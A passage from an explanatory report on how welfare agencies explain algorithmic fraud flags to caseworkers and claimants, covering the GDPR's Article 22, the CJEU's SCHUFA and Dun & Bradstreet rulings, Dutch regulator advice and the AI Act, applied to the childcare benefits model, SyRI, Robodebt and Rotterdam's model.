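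An agency can include random claims in the first stage without deceiving anyone. The system would show the caseworker which files were random only after he had recorded his view. He could then tell each claimant truthfully why he was calling, which he could not do if he still didn't know which claims were random.

In the first stage, though, the caseworker has to work only from the file and wait to contact the claimant until he knows what to ask. If he writes to her for every document he can think of before he learns the reason for the flag, she bears the whole burden of blind review and gains nothing from the disclosure.

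The second stage can leave out the score. A caseworker who knows that two rents conflict learns nothing useful from knowing that the claim ranked eleventh that month, and the rank may make him less willing to believe the tenant's explanation. Analysts and auditors need both the scores and the comparisons between groups that revealed the nationality pattern in the second Dutch pilot.

For a simple factual mismatch, it is probably not worthwhile to have the caseworker read the file before seeing the reason for the flag. If the records show that a claimant owns the flat she says she rents, reading her file blind first would only delay checking who owns it. Separating the two stages is more useful when the reason is open to interpretation, or when the agency is still finding out whether its indicators work.

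### Time, the file and permission to stop

Even a good reason for a flag is useless to a caseworker who can't act on it. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* includes a case study of a black-box fraud model from a major Dutch city, and criticises work on explainable AI for focusing on models and neglecting the institutions around them. The cases in the Netherlands and Australia support this.

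The simplest condition is that the caseworker has enough time. In the first Dutch pilot, conversations with claimants could make a check much longer, and a manager who counts closed files will be tempted to cut those conversations short. The caseworker then knows the reason for the flag but still sends a standard letter.

He also needs the records behind the reason. If the system shows him that the rents conflict but not the landlord's figure or its date, he can only repeat the flag to the tenant and ask her to disprove it. Centrelink put Australians in much the same position when it asked them to disprove an average.

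Authority to act on the reasons is harder to provide. Centrelink staff who understood income averaging were not allowed to treat the false debts as errors, and until late 2019 Dutch caseworkers had to follow their office's all-or-nothing reading of the law.

As designed, Amsterdam's process handled this condition better. The enforcement employee who made the first check could decide that an application was not worth investigating and return it for ordinary processing. Under the successor model at the Benefits Office, caseworkers could also end a check by raising a benefit that was too low, or by referring someone who was struggling with the forms to a colleague for personal help. A caseworker who calls the tenant and learns that she added her energy bill to her rent needs to be able to correct the rent, tell her what he has done and close the file.

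## Legal rights to an explanation since the scandals

A caseworker who knows why a claimant was flagged may withhold the reason unless the law entitles the claimant to it. In the European Union, that entitlement comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, whose main duties for benefit systems do not apply yet. Both laws grant a right to an explanation of decisions, so the main legal question is whether a flag counts as a decision or only comes before one.

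### When a computer decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right works as a ban, so nobody has to invoke it. The ban doesn't apply if the organisation needs the decision for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law permits the decision and protects the person's rights. Only the last exception is much use to a benefits agency. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law may permit such decisions.

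An organisation that decides this way must tell people so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain what the processing could mean for them. Articles 13 and 14 require it to do this without being asked, and Article 15 lets people request the same information.

The GDPR requires agencies to provide information about a model's logic "at least" for solely automated decisions. Agencies may provide it in other cases, but the GDPR does not clearly oblige them to, which leaves a large gap. Suppose a model flags the nurse's claim for childcare benefit, and a caseworker reads her invoices and lowers the amount. The agency can argue that it owes her no information about the model's logic because a person made the decision.

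### A score that banks almost always followed

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, narrowed this gap in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

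The court held that SCHUFA's calculation of a score could itself be an automated decision, because it interpreted "decision" broadly. The score significantly affected the woman because, according to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, Article 22 applies to the score, even though the lender formally makes the decision.

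The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would be unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had refused nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A parent dealing with the Benefits Office was in much the same position, because the caseworkers who spoke to parents by phone did not have the scorecard, which the analysts held. The main difference is that the analysts and caseworkers worked for the same organisation, so it could not claim that the information belonged to somebody else.

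How far the ruling helps a flagged claimant depends on whether the decision is taken to be the check or the later cut in benefit. Selection at the Benefits Office led to a check, so the score was linked to the check at least as closely as to the outcome in SCHUFA, but being checked is usually less serious than being refused a loan. Losing a benefit is clearly serious, but caseworkers lowered the amount in roughly two thirds of the selected cases, well short of "almost all", and they could not have drawn strongly on a score they had never seen. A parent relying on SCHUFA would therefore do better to argue that the check itself had harmed her, for example by delaying money she needed for the nursery bill.

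Sweden's practice of sending the highest-scoring parents straight to fraud investigators is a closer match, because the score determined what kind of investigation they faced without anyone having to agree with it first.

### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU addressed what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this inadequate, and its decision became final. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing new.

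The woman went back to court. An expert appointed by the judge said she needed her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. For the Dutch childcare model, most of the expert's basic list could have come from the scorecard and the claimant's file.

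The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. She needs this to give her view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either.

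An organisation must explain its model even if the model is complicated. If the ruling applied to a flag from Rotterdam's model, the city would have had to give the recipient a short, accurate account of what had mattered in her case. Sending her the model's 500 decision trees would not have met that duty, and the city could not have refused to explain the flag because there were so many trees.

The court suggested that a national judge could, for example, find it sufficient to tell someone how much a change in her data would have changed the result. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 55 points, an agency could tell the nurse that she would have scored 48 if her nursery had been at the average distance. As with any counterfactual explanation, the agency could choose a change that made the model look harmless. But the nurse would also have to be able to understand which of her data the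 model had used, so a letter that mentioned only distance and concealed the use of nationality would probably not be enough.

The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Companies cannot decide for themselves that a trade secret outweighs the right to an explanation. If they believe an explanation would reveal a trade secret or expose other people's data, they must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

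The Dutch state did not offer the judges in the SyRI case a private showing of this kind. The comparison is imperfect, because the CJEU ruling concerned trade secrets and other people's data, not the fear that people would evade a fraud model. The GDPR allows national laws to restrict access for certain public purposes, but a restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the law must specify its scope and safeguards. It would be odd if a judge could inspect a company's secret formula but not a ministry's, though the CJEU did not decide that point. The ruling applies more directly when a contractor owns the model, as in Nissewaard, and claims that it is secret.

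The rights above apply to automated decisions covered by Article 22. Claimants outside it still have the ordinary right of access to their personal data, which the CJEU confirmed includes a credit profile that a company has generated. By the same reasoning, the nurse could ask for her risk score and the distance recorded for her nursery, but she would not learn how many points the distance added to her score.

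### The Dutch authority's test for caseworkers

The Dutch government needed to know whether these rules covered the selection of tax returns and benefit claims. In March 2024 its lawyers thought that automated risk selection could probably count as automated decision-making under Article 22. The government then asked the data protection authority for guidance.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) is the most detailed official guidance in the Netherlands on how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated selection tools. It applies the law to income tax returns but also sets general conditions for risk selection by public bodies. It is advice, not a ruling, and the authority did not investigate how any agency worked in practice.

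The authority treats the choice of whether to select a file as a decision based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. This applies to everyone the system scores, so a model that marks 1 percent of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99 percent as low risk.

Article 22 bans such a decision only if the consequences are serious enough. In the authority's view, it is normally not serious enough that someone has to answer questions or spend some time on an ordinary check, or that a real mistake is more likely to come to light. An unannounced home visit may be serious enough if it results purely from automatic selection. Repeated intrusive investigations may also be serious enough, as may a risk label that an agency keeps for years or shares with others.

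The authority also thought that receiving a tax assessment later was not a significant effect. That conclusion is harder to apply to benefits, because people can usually wait for a tax bill but not for money they need to pay a nursery.

Agencies may select files automatically without a special law if any consequences come only after "meaningful human intervention". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens requires the caseworker to know how the selection rule or algorithm works and how it influences the eventual decision, and to be able to judge whether the selection was justified in the case at hand. Most agencies would say they meet the condition because a caseworker reads every file, but that alone is not enough. If a computer in effect selects who gets a home visit and the official does not know how, the visit is an unlawful automated decision unless a specific law allows it.

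Under this test, the old Benefits Office could not have relied on its human review, even if a caseworker had read the invoices carefully. Rotterdam's officials also reportedly did not know how the city had selected the person in front of them.

The test is hard to reconcile with blind review, because an official must know the reason for a selection to judge whether it was justified. The two-stage check described earlier might satisfy both aims if the caseworker reads the reason before contacting the claimant or taking any step against her. If the agency never shows the caseworker the reason, another official who knows it would need to assess the selection first.

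### When the claimant must hear the reason

The advice may help claimants most through agencies' duty under Dutch administrative law to give proper reasons for their decisions, a duty that does not depend on Article 22. The authority concludes that if risk selection led an agency to consider a decision or to handle an application in a particular way, the agency must in principle tell the person the reason for the selection. It must do so by the time it announces the decision. In support, the authority cites a December 2020 judgment of the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest Dutch court for social security.

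The nurse's letter would then have to include the reason for selection as well as the reason for the decision. A parent with a valid claim would also be entitled to know why it was selected, even when the office approved it. American lenders don't have to give that reason to people they only examine more closely.

The agency may withhold details before a check if disclosing them would seriously undermine it. After the check, it could still give a more abstract reason if a valid law restricted the right to information for the sake of supervision, but the authority knew of no Dutch law that did so. A general provision allows public bodies to restrict people's rights, but the authority considers it invalid because it leaves each agency to set the limits on its own duties.

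The authority also expects an agency to explain which rules it used, why they were relevant, and how it developed and validated them. It says some criteria, such as the weights in a neural network, cannot be tested properly. An agency may not use such criteria to select people, because someone who suspected discrimination would be unable to prove it in court. That would be a serious obstacle to a deep-learning tool like Nissewaard's. It is less clear whether the ban covers boosted trees like Rotterdam's, since outsiders were able to test that model once they had the file.

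People disagree about whether the advice is too lenient. Critics can point out that the SCHUFA ruling treated a score as a decision, whereas the advice lets an agency avoid the ban by placing an official between the score and its consequences. Palmen told parliament that nothing in the advice showed a less strict reading than the court's. The advice and the ruling are compatible if the official really exercises judgement, because he then does not draw strongly on the score. Neither the court nor the authority has said how often the official must disagree with the score. The government conceded in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025) that the standards for automated risk selection had not yet settled.

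### What agencies were doing in 2025

A year after the advice, few agencies seem to have followed the part about telling people. For *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) sent a questionnaire to 86 public bodies, received 36 complete responses and held group interviews with eleven organisations. A network of these bodies commissioned the study and the interior ministry paid for it. The researchers relied on what the organisations told them and did not check the tools, so the findings are only indicative.

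Some organisations showed caseworkers the decision tree behind a selection, while others did not, in some cases because they wanted staff to judge the file without prejudice. One interviewee acknowledged that staff received no explanation of what the system had done and that this fell just short of the authority's standard. At another organisation, which used its tool to offer people extra help, advisers could not have explained to a client how the tool produced a score.

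The organisations did not mention in their decisions that risk selection had played a part. All but one were struggling to decide whether to tell people about it, and how much to say. Many thought there was little to report because selection had no effect on how they handled a case, an argument the Benefits Office could also have made about its old model.

Drouen and colleagues got the impression that Article 22's ban did not apply to the tools described to them, because a person handled each file before anything happened to the citizen. That is difficult to accept for organisations whose staff did not know how the selection worked, because the authority defines meaningful human intervention as including that knowledge.

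The national Algorithm Register is a public website on which government bodies describe their algorithms. A claimant may learn from an entry what data a model uses, but not whether the model flagged her or why. Several organisations doubted that many citizens benefited from the register, and most considered a reference to it insufficient. It is probably more useful to journalists and lawyers, who can learn from an entry which documents to request. A claimant who finds the right entry could also ask the agency for her own value on each indicator.

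In August 2025 the data protection authority asked the tax administration to submit, by 1 December, a plan for testing its selection tools against the 2024 advice (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

### The AI Act and models that only select

The AI Act, which avoids the word "solely", places most of its duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some that assist a human decision. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

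These duties were to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Public bodies have until 2030 to make some systems already in use comply.

It is unclear whether Annex III covers a model that only selects claims for checks. An agency could argue that its model does not evaluate eligibility, since a caseworker does that afterwards, and that a score does not change anyone's benefit. This argument has some merit because the annex does not mention selection for checks or fraud detection in benefits.

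The act's high-risk list probably covers the models discussed here. A system that predicts which claims are incorrect is roughly assessing whether people are entitled to what they receive, and the agency uses it to find benefits to reduce or reclaim. The act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. An agency could not use that exemption for a system that scored claimants on their personal characteristics. The high-risk duties are not yet in force, so no court has had to apply them to such a model.

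If the duties do apply, four articles matter most for explanations:

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 13 | The supplier must make the system transparent enough for the agency to interpret its output, and provide instructions |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, watch for automation bias and disregard the output |
| 26 | The agency must appoint competent overseers with training and authority, keep logs, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them |
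| 86 | A person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements |

Articles 13 and 14 would not necessarily give the caseworker reasons for a flag. They require someone competent to understand the output, and the Benefits Office could have nominated its analysts, who already understood it. The Dutch authority's test is stricter because it applies to the official handling the case. The logs may also be deleted too soon to help with compensation, since Article 26 sets a minimum of only six months unless other law requires longer.

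Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a right to know the reason for a flag. It covers decisions that officials make based on a high-risk system's output, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A nurse whose benefit was lowered after a flag could invoke it even if a caseworker made the decision.

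The agency could resist by replying that it lowered the benefit because of an invoice, not the model's output. Or it could accept the request and write that the model selected the nurse's claim for review. That would be true, but it would leave out the distance to her nursery. The courts would have to decide whether it is a "clear and meaningful" explanation, as Article 86 requires. The CJEU's reasoning in the Austrian case suggests that it should not be enough, because the nurse could not use it to challenge anything.

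Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A person whose case falls under Article 22 of the GDPR would normally rely on the GDPR, and can do so now.

### The four systems under these rules

The table applies the current rules to the four historical systems, as if all had operated in the European Union and the AI Act's postponed duties were already in force. The entries are assessments, not findings by a court.

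| System | Solely automated decision under the GDPR? | Reason owed to the person | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits model | Arguably, because selection put payments on hold before a caseworker looked | Yes on the Dutch authority's reading, with the decision at the latest | Probably, if trained scorecards count as AI and selecting claims counts as evaluating eligibility |
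| SyRI | Uncertain: analysts reviewed the potential hits, but the minister registered and shared the reports | Probably, if an agency later took a decision because of the report | Doubtful if people wrote all the rules |
| Robodebt | Yes, where the system raised a debt without a person's judgement | Yes, including how averaging produced the debt | Probably not, because people wrote the calculation |
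| Rotterdam's model | Arguably, where officials investigated people without knowing how the model worked | Yes on the Dutch authority's reading, despite the complexity | Probably |

The childcare case is stronger than it first appears because the payment hold began before a caseworker reviewed the claim. The Benefits Office could still point to his review in its defence.

Robodebt would be most open to challenge under the GDPR, and the AI Act might not cover it at all. The act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as dividing a year's earnings by 26. The man who lost his job halfway through the year would therefore have to rely on the GDPR. Under the Austrian ruling, he could demand a plain account of how the department calculated the A$2,275.
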